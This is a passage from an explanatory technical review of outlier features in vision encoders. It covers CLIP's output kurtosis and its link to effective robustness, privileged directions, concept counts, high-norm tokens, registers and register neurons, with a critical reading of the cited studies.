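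Each of the 16 models has a counterpart fine-tuned on ImageNet for 10 epochs. Four more models, trained from scratch on ImageNet's labels alone, serve as controls. The ViT-L/14 has no such control because its training from scratch did not converge. The last three models are ResNet-50s trained with CLIP's method on ImageNet-Captions, which pairs ImageNet photographs with text that accompanied them online. One was trained on titles only, one on titles and descriptions, and one on titles, descriptions and tags.

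These controls are closer to CLIP than off-the-shelf ResNets are. Crabbé and colleagues trained their supervised ResNets with AdamW and gave them CLIP's final attention layer. The ImageNet-Captions models also share CLIP's loss. The supervised Vision Transformers are public checkpoints, so their training may differ from CLIP's in other ways.

All measurements use the encoder's final output, a single vector per image. The group chose this layer because only its output reaches the classifier, and because fine-tuning often changed it more than any other layer. LLaMA2's massive activations would not show up at this layer. The outliers in CLIP's output also differ from the high-norm tokens that Ro and colleagues identified. Those tokens were defined by the length of individual patch vectors, with a cut-off of 60 in ViT-B/16 and 100 in larger encoders.

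### Effective robustness

To test robustness, the group averaged each model's accuracy over five alternatives to the ImageNet test set. ImageNet-V2 is a new collection of similar photographs, ImageNet-R contains artworks and other renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings. ObjectNet shows everyday objects in unusual positions, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong.

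A model that does better on ImageNet usually does better on these sets too. For models trained on ImageNet, Taori and colleagues found in 2020 that the two accuracies lie almost on a straight line after a logit transformation, $\operatorname{logit}(a) = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$. Effective robustness is the accuracy above that line. With $A_I$ as accuracy on ImageNet and $A_S$ as average accuracy on the shifted sets,

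$$\mathrm{ER} = A_S - \operatorname{logit}^{-1}\big(0.76\,\operatorname{logit}(A_I) - 1.49\big).$$

Crabbé and colleagues obtained the slope and intercept from the accuracies that Taori's group had collected, with a correlation of 0.99.

OpenAI's ViT-B/16 gets 68% on ImageNet. The logit of 0.68 is 0.754, so the line gives an expected logit of $0.76 \times 0.754 - 1.49 = -0.917$ on the shifted sets, or an accuracy of about 29%. The model gets 60%, so its effective robustness is 31 percentage points. Fine-tuning raises its ImageNet accuracy to 81% but lowers its shifted accuracy to 55%, which reduces its effective robustness to 14 points. The supervised ViT-B/16 gets 80% on ImageNet and 41% on the shifted sets, for an effective robustness of only 2 points.

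A model can have high effective robustness and still have low accuracy on the shifted sets. The ResNet-50 pretrained on YFCC-15M gets 18% on them, compared with 30% for the supervised ResNet-50. But it gets only 32% on ImageNet, and the line predicts 11% on the shifted sets for a model with that accuracy. Its effective robustness is therefore 7 points, while the supervised model's is under 1. The ImageNet-Captions models get 25% to 28% on ImageNet and 9% or 10% on the shifted sets, almost exactly as the line predicts.

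Effective robustness also depends on the reference dataset. Crabbé and colleagues cite work by Zhouxing Shi's group in which no model, including CLIP, was significantly more robust than the others once YFCC-15M was added to ImageNet as a reference. Other shifts can hurt CLIP more than ImageNet models. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* describes animal photographs grouped by background, where changing the background hurts CLIP models but has limited effect on ImageNet models. The comparison is somewhat biased against CLIP because the groups were chosen for large drops in a CLIP model's accuracy, but it still shows that robustness to the five ImageNet shifts need not extend to others.

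### Kurtosis at the encoder's output

For each test photograph, Crabbé and colleagues computed the kurtosis across the channels of the output vector, then averaged the results over photographs. The table gives the 2023 values, with effective robustness (ER) in percentage points. Arrows show the change from the zero-shot model to its fine-tuned version.

| Encoder | Pretraining data | ER | Kurtosis |
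|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | OpenAI | 21 → 8 | 73.6 → 4.6 |
| ResNet-50 | YFCC-15M | 7 → 1 | 8.0 → 3.9 |
| ResNet-50 | CC-12M | 14 → 7 | 8.2 → 4.0 |
| ResNet-50 | None (supervised) | Under 1 | 2.9 |
| ResNet-101 | OpenAI | 24 → 11 | 32.1 → 3.4 |
| ResNet-101 | YFCC-15M | 9 → 3 | 7.3 → 3.5 |
| ResNet-101 | None (supervised) | Under 1 | 2.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 31 → 14 | 81.0 → 3.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 24 → 13 | 10.9 → 3.4 |
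| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 26 → 12 | 25.2 → 3.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | DataComp | 27 → 15 | 24.3 → 3.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | None (supervised) | 2 | 4.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 24 → 10 | 74.6 → 3.1 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 24 → 13 | 19.5 → 3.1 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 27 → 12 | 12.1 → 3.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | None (supervised) | 1 | 3.9 |

All the zero-shot models have a kurtosis well above 3, the value for a Gaussian, while the fine-tuned and supervised models lie between 2.9 and 4.6. The ImageNet-Captions models, which the group added in 2024, are also near 3. To the researchers' knowledge, theirs was the first report of outlier features outside language models and transformers. Neither softmax attention nor AdamW is enough to produce outliers at the output, since the supervised ResNets were trained with AdamW and end in the same softmax attention layer as CLIP's ResNets.

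Crabbé and colleagues describe the outliers as typically several orders of magnitude above the average activation. However, their formula averages positive and negative values, which can nearly cancel, so the ratio could be huge even for a modest outlier. If one channel out of 512 caused the kurtosis of 81.0 and the others looked Gaussian, that channel would be about 18 times their typical size. For a kurtosis of 10.9, it would be about 9 times their typical size.

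The gap between zero-shot and supervised models is clear, but kurtosis is a poor measure of a model's robustness. Across the 12 zero-shot models in the table, the rank correlation between kurtosis and effective robustness is about 0.59, but it drops to about 0.02 without the three models pretrained on YFCC-15M or CC-12M. For example, the ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-2B is slightly more robust than OpenAI's, with a sixth of the kurtosis. A model with low kurtosis can also be robust. The fine-tuned DataComp model keeps 15 points of effective robustness with a kurtosis of 3.1, lower than that of the supervised ViT-B/16.

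The group's wording changed in the same direction, from saying in 2023 that "all" robust models had outlier features to saying in 2024 that "many" did. All 12 of the original zero-shot models had a kurtosis above 7, so the exceptions are probably among the four ViT-L/14 models added later.

NoCLIP, another exception, appeared in an appendix that the 2024 version omits. It is a ViT-B/16 trained first on the YFCC-15M images without their text, then on a subset with class labels. It had 4 points of effective robustness and a kurtosis of 3.4, but no outlier features by the group's own measure. The group still counted it as support for the broader pattern because it had a privileged direction.

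CoCa, a relative of CLIP, shows the same pattern in two versions pretrained on LAION-2B. Fine-tuning the ViT-B/32 version lowered its kurtosis from 12.0 to 3.6 and its effective robustness from 24 to 14 points. In the ViT-L/14 version, kurtosis fell from 15.5 to 4.6 and effective robustness from 34 to 21 points. However, CoCa also learns from image–text pairs, so it is not a very different kind of model from CLIP.

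They also averaged the weights of each zero-shot model and its fine-tuned version in different proportions. For the OpenAI and LAION models, kurtosis and effective robustness both fell gradually as the fine-tuned share rose. For the YFCC-15M and CC-12M models, effective robustness peaked at a fine-tuned share of 40%, and kurtosis began to drop substantially after that point. The concept count showed the same pattern, but the group no longer considers it a sign of robustness. Many properties that fine-tuning changes would probably show this pattern too.

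Crabbé and colleagues suggest that practitioners could use outlier features to gauge a model's robustness without shifted data. In this pool, the check would wrongly flag as non-robust the fine-tuned models that are still fairly robust. It also needs testing on other kinds of non-robust models, since all seven in the pool had trained only on ImageNet photographs. With so few controls, high kurtosis could be a sign of robustness or of never having trained on ImageNet. The group favours large and diverse pretraining data as a common cause.

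### A possible link to the gap between images and captions

The average kurtosis does not show whether the same channels are large for every photograph. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) gives indirect evidence that some are. It studies why CLIP's image and caption embeddings occupy separate regions of the output space, and compares each channel's average over images with its average over captions. In OpenAI's ViT-B/16, most channels had similar averages, but a few differed greatly, and two were enough to separate images from captions perfectly. These channels varied a lot within one of the two groups and hardly at all within the other.

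If the outliers in image embeddings are the same channels, they may have little influence on classification. Suppose a channel is 0.6 for a photograph and about 0.05 in every class caption. It adds about 0.03 to the cosine for every class, so it can't change which class scores highest. A channel that is nearly constant over images but varies between captions would act as a fixed bias for or against each class.

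Schrodi and colleagues set these channels to zero one after another, starting with the largest differences, and rescaled the vectors to length one each time. Performance fell sharply and then partly recovered. This shows that the channels matter to the embeddings' geometry. But rescaling also changes the weight of all the other channels, and they attribute the drop to the zeroing and the reweighting together. They did not measure kurtosis, so the link to Crabbé's outliers remains a conjecture. The image–caption loss can't fully explain the outliers, since the ImageNet-Captions models were trained with it and had none.

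### Privileged directions

A large channel has no effect on the predictions if the classifier ignores it. To see what the classifier uses, Crabbé and colleagues applied a singular value decomposition to its weight matrix,

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Each term projects the image's vector onto a direction $v_i$, multiplies the result by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and distributes it over the class scores in the proportions given by $u_i$. The directions $v_i$ are at right angles to one another. The group's importance score combines how strongly the classifier weights a direction with how closely the image vectors $h^{(n)}$ align with it:

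$$\mathrm{Importance}(i) = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big|\cos(v_i, h^{(n)})\big|.$$

A privileged direction is one that scores far above the average. Every robust zero-shot model had one, typically orders of magnitude above most other directions. Fine-tuned models usually had a weaker one, although it became stronger in the YFCC-15M ResNets. Supervised models had none. The main text of the 2024 version says the ImageNet-Captions models have privileged directions, but an appendix describes theirs as only slightly above the rest. Either way, the group concluded that privileged directions do not indicate robustness.

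A privileged direction may also have a simpler source than outlier features, namely the similarity between captions. In a zero-shot classifier, the rows of $W$ are embeddings of captions such as "a photo of a lion" and "a photo of a teapot". Suppose $W$ has 1,000 rows of length one in 512 dimensions, with an average cosine of 0.5 between them. The direction they share then accounts for at least half of the sum of the squared singular values. If the rest is spread evenly over the other directions, the shared direction's singular value is about 23 times each of the others.

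Suppose also that photographs have an average cosine of 0.3 with this direction, compared with about 0.035 for a random direction. Its importance is then nearly 200 times that of the others. But if all captions contain it equally, it adds the same amount to every class score and does not affect the prediction. This would explain why ImageNet-Captions models can have a privileged direction without outliers, but not why NoCLIP has one, since its classifier does not consist of captions. Subtracting the average row from $W$ before the decomposition would test this explanation.

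#### Removing the less important directions

The group then set singular values to zero, starting with the smallest. They could remove 80% of the directions without substantially affecting accuracy or effective robustness. In the 2023 version, they inferred that privileged directions play a crucial role in robustness. But the experiment always kept the privileged direction, along with about 100 others in a 512-dimensional encoder, so it does not show what the privileged direction contributes. Removing that direction alone would have been more informative.

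In the 2024 version, Crabbé and colleagues repeated the test on fine-tuned and supervised models, which also tolerated the loss of 80% of their directions. Low rank evidently isn't specific to robust models, so they moved the result to an appendix. Beyond 80%, the supervised models lost ImageNet accuracy faster than the others. The team takes this as a sign that the top directions of zero-shot models separate the classes better.

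#### What the privileged directions respond to

The researchers interpreted the privileged directions by looking for labelled concepts that each one detects well. In both of OpenAI's ViT-B encoders, the top three were "meshed", "flecked" and "perforated". In OpenAI's ResNet-50 the top two were "knitted" and "chequered", and in its ResNet-101 they were "moon bounce" (a bouncy castle) and "inflatable bounce game". After fine-tuning, the top concepts were more concrete, including "tennis court", "mountain pass" and "flight of stairs".

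The group concludes that robust models tend to encode generic textures in these directions, but the top concept is a texture in only seven of the 13 zero-shot models listed. It is "temple" in the ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-400M, and in the two DataComp models no concept reaches the study's threshold for being encoded.

### Counting concepts

The concept labels come from Broden, a dataset of 63,305 images with 1,197 concepts, including scenes, objects, parts, textures, colours and materials. For each concept, Crabbé and colleagues took equal numbers of images with and without it, then projected the images' vectors onto each direction $v_i$. They counted the concept as encoded if the projection onto at least one direction separated the two sets with an average precision of 0.9 or more.

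Average precision is calculated from a ranking of the images by projection. For each image that has the concept, precision is the share of images up to and including that rank that have it. Average precision is the mean of these shares. For example, if three of six images have the concept and they rank 1st, 2nd and 4th, the shares are 1, 1 and 0.75. Their mean is 0.917, which passes the threshold.

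The next table gives the 2023 counts, again with arrows for fine-tuning. The last column is the average number of concepts that pass the threshold on a single direction in the zero-shot model.

| Encoder | Pretraining data | Concepts | Concepts per direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | OpenAI | 507 → 311 | 3.0 |
| ResNet-50 | YFCC-15M | 652 → 602 | 6.4 |
| ResNet-50 | CC-12M | 647 → 584 | 5.3 |
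| ResNet-50 | None (supervised) | 418 | |
| ResNet-101 | OpenAI | 489 → 323 | 3.5 |
| ResNet-101 | YFCC-15M | 604 → 568 | 7.8 |
| ResNet-101 | None (supervised) | 397 | |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 702 → 555 | 14.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 672 → 574 | 11.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 733 → 582 | 16.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | DataComp | 701 → 527 | 14.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | None (supervised) | 635 | |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 689 → 557 | 14.1 |
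| ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 676 → 550 | 11.5 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 672 → 527 | 11.1 |
| ViT-B/32 | None (supervised) | 559 | |

Within each architecture, every zero-shot model encodes more concepts than its fine-tuned and supervised counterparts. In 2023, the group took this as a second signature of robustness, but the same table contained strong evidence against that interpretation. All four fine-tuned OpenAI models encode fewer concepts than the supervised models, even though they are more robust. The YFCC-15M ResNet-50 encodes 145 more concepts than OpenAI's ResNet-50 but has a third of the effective robustness.

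Two ImageNet-Captions models, one trained on titles and the other on titles and descriptions, encoded about as many concepts as some robust models but were not robust themselves. Adding tags to the text reduced the count to barely more than the supervised ResNet-50's, and the number of concepts per direction fell from 10.5 to 4.5. In the 2024 version, the researchers therefore stopped treating concept count as a sign of robustness and linked it to language supervision instead.

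The three models have the same architecture and were trained on the same photographs, so the difference between them is fair evidence that the text affects the count. The group suggests that tags may be less diverse than titles. However, an encoder can reach a high count without text. NoCLIP encoded 621 concepts and the supervised ViT-B/16 encoded 635, both more than OpenAI's CLIP ResNets.

### Whether the counts show superposition

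Crabbé and colleagues conclude that CLIP's features superpose many concepts and are highly polysemantic. The concept counts seem to support this, because they exceed the number of output dimensions. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 encodes 702 concepts, and the LAION-2B version encodes 733. *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* (Grzywaczewski, Płudowski and Biecek, 2026) lists 512 channels for CLIP's ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32.

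CLIP may not use all of its dimensions. Grzywaczewski and colleagues removed the directions along which its embeddings varied least. Removing 21 of 512 from ViT-B/16 left its top-5 accuracy on ImageNet at 88.5%. Removing 164 of 768 from ViT-L/14 lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 91.1%, while removing the same number at random lowered it to 89.3%.

However, having more labels than dimensions does not establish superposition. The probing method tests neither of the two conditions in the definition. It can't detect partial overlap because it considers only a fixed set of perpendicular directions, so two concepts either share a direction completely or use separate ones. It also doesn't test whether a single decoder can recover the concepts, because it checks each concept separately, against images that lack it.

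Correlated concepts can pass this test together without interfering. In OpenAI's ResNet-101, "moon bounce" and "inflatable bounce game" both reach an average precision of 0.99 on the same direction, which can serve for both because they are practically the same thing. In the YFCC-15M ResNet-50, "polka dotted" and "dotted" are both among the top three concepts on one direction. The group argues that the concepts must be distinct because Broden has no duplicates, but it evidently has near-synonyms. If the 702 concepts consisted entirely of pairs of near-synonyms, there would be only 351 independent concepts, which would fit into 512 dimensions at right angles.

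The number of concepts per direction also suggests that the concepts are heavily correlated. In OpenAI's ViT-B/16, each of 512 directions is linked to an average of 14.5 concepts, which makes about 7,400 concept-direction pairs. With 702 concepts, that is an average of more than ten perpendicular directions per concept. A layer short of room would be unlikely to use so many directions for each concept. More likely, each direction carries a broad property that many related concepts share.

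Chance could raise the counts further if some concepts have very few images. With five images that have a concept and five that do not, 8 of the 252 possible orders reach an average precision of 0.9, so random rankings would reach that threshold for about 16 of 512 directions. With dozens of images in each group, this would almost never happen. Chance matters less when comparing a model with its fine-tuned version, since both are tested on the same images, but it makes the absolute count hard to compare with the width. The study does not include an untrained encoder as a baseline for chance.

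The count also depends on which directions one examines. The 2023 version repeated the analysis on single channels instead of the directions $v_i$, and the count fell from 507 to 395 for OpenAI's ResNet-50 and from 702 to 648 for its ViT-B/16. Zero-shot models still encoded more concepts than fine-tuned ones, and the 2024 version reports that other thresholds, from 0.8 to 0.95, led to the same conclusions, so the comparison between models is fairly stable even though the counts vary.

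A better test would use concepts that vary independently across images. The test would fit a single decoder to all of them, measure how accurately it recovers each concept on new images, and compute the angles between the concepts' directions. It could also include photographs that contain only one concept of a pair, to expose interference that the present method can't detect.

Even as a rough measure of how much a layer encodes, the concept count does not consistently rise and fall with the outliers. Fine-tuning lowers both kurtosis and the concept count, but OpenAI's model has by far the highest kurtosis of the zero-shot ResNet-50s and the fewest concepts of those with published counts. The ImageNet-Captions models trained on titles and descriptions have many concepts and no outliers.

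## Outlier features in other vision models and other kinds of data

Crabbé's group looked only at an encoder's final output, and mainly at models trained on captions or ImageNet labels. Most studies of other vision models look at earlier layers, where the large values occur at individual image patches. These models differ in size, training data and objective, so comparing them gives some idea of which of these factors matter.

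### High-norm tokens and registers

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, noticed isolated bright spots in the attention maps of Vision Transformers, often on plain background. The spots appeared in DeiT-III, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, but not in DINOv2's predecessor, DINO. DeiT-III learns from class labels and OpenCLIP from captions. DINO and DINOv2 learn from images alone, by training one network to match another network's output on a different crop of the same picture.

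In DINOv2's 40-layer ViT-g, the spots were high-norm tokens. Most patch vectors had a length between 0 and 100 at the output, but 2.37% were longer than 150. The long vectors began to stand out around layer 15 and appeared only after the first third of training. Of six model sizes, only the three largest (Large, Huge and giant) had them.

The affected patches closely resembled their neighbours, so the network could discard their content and lose little information. Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on one token at a time to find out what the tokens held instead. The last column gives the result for the class token, an extra input token whose output vector represents the whole image.

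| Task | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch in the image | 41.7% | 22.8% | |
| ImageNet class | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Aircraft model | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Car model | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

High-norm tokens thus hold less information about their own patch and much more about the whole image. Darcet's group concluded that large, well-trained models learn to recognize redundant patches and reuse those patches' tokens to store global information.

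If so, giving the model spare tokens should keep the long vectors out of the patches. The researchers added registers, learnable input tokens that the model discards at the output, and retrained DeiT-III, OpenCLIP and DINOv2. The long vectors then appeared in the registers instead of the patches, even with only one register. On the aircraft task, a register reached 71.1% accuracy, close to the 73.3% of the long-vector patches in a model without registers.

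Registers hardly changed ImageNet classification accuracy, which rose from 84.3% to 84.8% for DINOv2 and stayed at 84.7% for DeiT-III. They helped much more with finding objects without labels, which relies on clean patch vectors. DINOv2's score on one standard dataset rose from 35.3 to 55.4. OpenCLIP's fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1, apparently because the value vectors used for this task already filtered out the outliers.

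The size threshold does not hold for other model families. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on public checkpoints and found at least as many high-norm tokens in OpenCLIP's base model as in its much larger ViT-H. They also found spots of high attention in DINOv2-L without matching high-norm tokens, and concluded that the two phenomena can occur separately. But they compared the two only at the last layer, and Mingjie Sun and colleagues had found that this model's massive activations are gone from that layer's output. In an appendix, Baxevanakis and colleagues map the token norms after every block of DINOv2-L, and those maps do show artifacts in the second half of the network.

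### Which Vision Transformers have massive activations

A vector can be long without any single channel being large, so the lengths alone don't show that these tokens are related to the massive activations of language models. Mingjie Sun's group looked at the individual channels.

| Model | Training objective | Training images | Massive activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L | Match images with captions | 400 million, with captions | Yes |
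| DINOv2 ViT-L | Match outputs across crops | 142 million | Yes |
| DINOv2 ViT-G with registers | Match outputs across crops | 142 million | Yes, but only in one register |
| DINOv2 ViT-S | Match outputs across crops | 142 million | No |
| MAE ViT-B and ViT-L | Fill in hidden patches | 1.28 million (ImageNet, without labels) | No |

CLIP and DINOv2 ViT-L each had fewer than four massive activations per image. As in language models, these activations occurred in fixed channels and kept nearly the same values from image to image. Unlike in language models, they occurred at varying tokens and first appeared in the middle or later layers. Setting the two largest to zero in CLIP's layer 13 sharply lowered its zero-shot accuracy, while setting them to their average values barely affected it.

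MAE (masked autoencoder) is less of an exception than it appears in the table. In the ViT-L version, channel 927 was large at every token of the example image. This resembles what is called a residual sink in language models, and it developed in training on 1.28 million images.

#### Storage or constant bias

Mingjie Sun and colleagues disagreed with Darcet's group about what registers do. They concluded that registers are constant biases, the role they also proposed for massive activations in language models. In their experiment, they replaced every register vector, at every layer, with its average over 10,000 images. If the model needed the registers for information about each image, accuracy should have dropped, but it only went from 86.3% to 86.2% in ViT-L and stayed at 87.0% in ViT-G.

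*Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) argues that the two findings are compatible. High-norm tokens from different images have almost the same direction, which makes them look constant, but this similarity comes from their few large channels. Take two vectors of 1,024 channels that both have 200 in the same channel and unrelated values of about 1 everywhere else. Their cosine is

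$$\frac{200^2}{200^2 + 1{,}023} \approx 0.975,$$

even though 1,023 of the 1,024 channels have nothing in common. If the next LayerNorm has a gain of 0.01 for the large channel and 1 for the others, the cosine drops to nearly zero. The next block then receives mostly the part that differs between images.

Replacing the registers probably did no harm because the class token already has the same information. When Baxevanakis and colleagues trained classifiers on DINOv2-S, the class token and the average patch gave 82.28%, and adding the registers gave 82.12%. So a high-norm token can hold a good description of the image that the model doesn't depend on, even though the model does depend on the token's large constant values.

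### DeiT-III and the size of the training data

DeiT-III learns only from class labels, and its high-norm tokens could be evidence against the idea that large, diverse pretraining data cause outliers, depending on which labelled dataset it was trained on. The training recipe exists for both standard ImageNet and ImageNet-22k. Darcet and colleagues used ImageNet-22k, which has about 14 million photographs in some 22,000 classes.

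That is about as many images as YFCC-15M and CC-12M contain, and CLIP encoders pretrained on those two datasets had high kurtosis at their output. The DeiT-III result therefore shows that a model can develop high-norm tokens without captions, but not that it can do so without a large dataset.

Baxevanakis and colleagues report high-norm tokens even in small DeiT-III models, which they say were trained on standard ImageNet. The evidence that this is a counterexample is mixed. They count the 2% of tokens with the highest norms in each model as outliers, so every model has some by definition. In the small version of DeiT-III, most norms lie between 200 and 900, with a tail up to about 1,400 and no separate high-norm group. In an appendix, they describe the result as noise rather than clear artifacts. They also name ImageNet-22k as DeiT-III's dataset in the introduction, so the training data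 for these checkpoints is uncertain.

Still, as with Darcet's high-norm tokens, a classifier did better on the longest tokens in the medium-sized DeiT-III (79.0%) than on the rest (69.2%). In DINOv2-S, which has no artifacts, the same comparison gave 57.0% and 55.6%.

The same paper contains a better counterexample, PVTv2, a Vision Transformer that shrinks its grid of patches in stages and was trained on standard ImageNet. In every size except the smallest, its vector lengths fell into two clearly separate groups, a pattern that doesn't depend on the 2% rule. One of these models, PVT-b2, has only 25.4 million parameters.

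PVT-b2's long tokens seem to have a different role. Classification accuracy was lower with them than with ordinary tokens (63.5% compared with 69.3%), and a linear classifier predicted their position with 100% accuracy. Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute the perfect score to the model's convolutions, which preserve spatial information. A simpler possibility is that the longest token is nearly always in the same place. The final grid has 7 × 7 positions, so the top 2% is about one token per image, and a classifier could easily predict a fixed position.

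DINOv2-S, by contrast, was trained on 142 million images and has no outliers. Comparing DINO with DINOv2 is less informative, because DINO has both smaller models and less data. (Baxevanakis and colleagues also list the 142-million-image dataset for DINO, but DINO came out two years before that dataset and was trained on standard ImageNet.) A large dataset therefore seems neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for high-norm tokens, although it may make them more likely or more pronounced.

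### Register neurons

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) examined how a trained network turns particular patches into high-norm tokens. In OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, it traced these tokens to the feed-forward block of layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons (the block's internal units) were consistently very active at the affected patches. In DINOv2's ViT-L, the high-norm tokens came from the feed-forward block of layer 17 and fewer than 25 neurons. Attention to the affected patches rose right after the high-norm tokens appeared, the same order as in LLaMA2.

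To find the responsible neurons automatically, the researchers averaged each neuron's activation over the high-norm patches of many images. They called the neurons with the highest averages register neurons. For OpenCLIP they kept ten, all from layers before the high norms emerge.

Neurons chosen this way will correlate with high-norm tokens even if they do nothing to create them, so Jiang and colleagues tested for causation by changing the neurons' activations. For each register neuron, they copied its highest activation to a patch they chose and set its activation to zero everywhere else. That patch became the high-norm token and attracted the attention, while the original high-norm tokens returned to normal. They could also do this with many patches at once, for example to arrange the high-norm tokens in the shape of a heart.

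They ran two controls on OpenCLIP. In the first, they repeated the intervention with the same number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer, and the chosen patch stayed ordinary. But random neurons usually have weaker activations, and that alone might have explained the result. In the second control, they gave the random neurons the activation values of the register neurons, and the patch still stayed ordinary. Strong activation is evidently not enough. Register neurons differ from the random ones in their output weights, which are large in a few shared channels, including 408 and 579. This is consistent with the fixed channels that Mingjie Sun's group found.

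Jiang and colleagues also moved the register neurons' activity out of the image patches and into an extra token made of zeros, without any retraining. OpenCLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet did not change. DINOv2's object-finding score rose from 32.2 to 53.8, nearly as high as the 56.2 of the version trained with registers. When they instead set the register neurons to zero, so that no token had the large values, OpenCLIP's accuracy fell by about 20%. The trained model therefore depends on these values, but they don't have to be in any particular patch.

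Moving the activity onto a patch also hides what the patch shows. Writing a wrong label on an object fooled CLIP in 50.5% of the test images. After the researchers moved the high-norm tokens onto the written text, this fell to 7.5%, about the same as when they painted over the text with its average colour (7.6%). This is more direct evidence that local information is lost than a linear classifier can give, because it shows the effect on the model's own answer.

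### Blank backgrounds

Uninformative patches are the obvious candidate for what the register neurons respond to. Kim, Yeom and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers*, tested this in SigLIP-B/16, an encoder that, like CLIP, learns from images and captions. They reasoned that outliers emerge later in image encoders because a language model can recognize a full stop or a start marker at once, while an image encoder needs several layers to detect unimportant patches. If so, making those patches easy to identify should make the outliers emerge in earlier layers.

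Blanking out the background of photographs, so that only the main object remained, made outliers larger and made them appear in earlier layers than with the original photographs. Removing the object and keeping the background left the curve almost unchanged.

Both results fit the idea that uninformative patches trigger the outliers. However, blanking a background removes its information and also makes many patches identical, and it produces pictures unlike most of the training data. Filling the background with varied but meaningless noise would help separate these effects. Kim and colleagues measured the largest value inside the feed-forward block, just before its second matrix, rather than in the residual stream. Because they used an already trained encoder, the experiment can show which inputs trigger the outliers, but not why training produced a mechanism that responds to them.

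Uninformative patches also seem to be interchangeable as attention sinks. Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025) found two or three massive tokens per image in CLIP's ViT-L/14 (*Artifacts and Attention Sinks*). When they masked one, another grew large and became the attention sink, and when they masked that one, the next did the same, in a roughly fixed order. A massive token thus seems to keep others in the image from growing large, which may be why there are so few at a time.

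### Diffusion transformers

A diffusion transformer generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. At every step it receives a timestep embedding, a vector that encodes how much noise remains, and often an embedding of a text prompt. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports massive activations in all layers of these transformers, at different model sizes. The magnitude of these activations depends mainly on the timestep embedding, and the text has a negligible effect.

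The paper traces them to the residual scaling factor. In the usual design, the network computes a multiplier for each channel from the timestep $t$ and applies it to a block's output before adding that output to the residual stream:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha(t)\odot F(h).$$

The multiplier $\alpha_k(t)$ is the same for every patch, so if it is large, channel $k$ can become large across the whole image, and the channel's size changes from one step to the next. This matches earlier work, cited in the paper, that found massive activations in fixed channels across all patches of a diffusion transformer.

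The outliers in diffusion transformers are also called massive activations, but they are closer to a residual sink than to the massive activations of LLaMA2. They vary with the amount of remaining noise and affect every patch, so a few uninformative patches can't explain them. The outliers may therefore come partly from a component that language models and CLIP don't have.

### Video and vision-language models

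High-norm tokens also occur in models that process video as well as still images. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) describes an image and video encoder that developed tokens like those in DINOv2. The encoder was trained in part with CLIP's method on an industrial-scale dataset. Adding registers improved its accuracy by 0.8% on a video benchmark and by 0.3% on ImageNet.

In a vision-language model, outliers in the vision encoder can affect the language model. LLaVA-Llama-3-8B passes the patch vectors from a CLIP encoder to a language model, which answers questions about the image. Jiang and colleagues found that the language model also attended strongly to the encoder's high-norm tokens, although they lay on irrelevant parts of the image. Moving the activity of 100 of the encoder's roughly 100,000 neurons to an extra token removed this misplaced attention. The average score over eight benchmarks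 was 46.2 before and after the change, so the misplaced attention had apparently done little to lower performance.

### Which suspected causes are present

The table lists the suspected causes for each family. "Adam" includes close variants such as LAMB, which DeiT-III uses.

| Family | Outliers reported | Softmax attention | Normalization | Adam | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Outlier features and massive activations | Yes | RMSNorm or LayerNorm | Yes | Usually very large, but children's stories were enough for high kurtosis |
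| CLIP Vision Transformers | High-norm tokens, massive activations, high output kurtosis | Yes | LayerNorm | Yes | 400 million pairs or more for most |
| CLIP ResNets | High output kurtosis | Last layer only | Batch normalization | Yes | 12 million to 400 million pairs |
| DINOv2, ViT-L and larger | High-norm tokens, massive activations | Yes | LayerNorm | Yes | 14 million or 142 million images |
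| DINOv2 ViT-S | None | Yes | LayerNorm | Yes | 142 million images |
| DINO | None | Yes | LayerNorm | Yes | 1.28 million images |
| MAE ViT-L | One channel large at all tokens | Yes | LayerNorm | Yes | 1.28 million images |
| DeiT-III | High-norm tokens | Yes | LayerNorm | Yes | 14 million images, disputed for 1.28 million |
| PVTv2, except the smallest | High-norm tokens | Yes | LayerNorm | Yes | 1.28 million images |
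| Diffusion transformers | Massive activations | Yes | LayerNorm, adjusted by timestep | Yes | Varies |

Softmax attention, normalization and Adam are present in every row, including the two without outliers. They may all be necessary for outliers, but they can't explain why DINOv2 ViT-L has high-norm tokens and ViT-S does not. Model size is the best explanation for that pair, but it doesn't explain the results for OpenCLIP and PVTv2. None of these vision studies removed one suspected cause and retrained the same model, apart from adding registers, which moved the outliers without eliminating them.

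The entries in the second column also come from different measurements. "None" for DINOv2 ViT-S means no unusually long patch vectors and no massive activations. It does not cover kurtosis at the output, which is the basis for the claim about CLIP. These studies did not report that measure for DINOv2, MAE or DeiT-III.

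## Whether large pretraining data cause both robustness and outlier features

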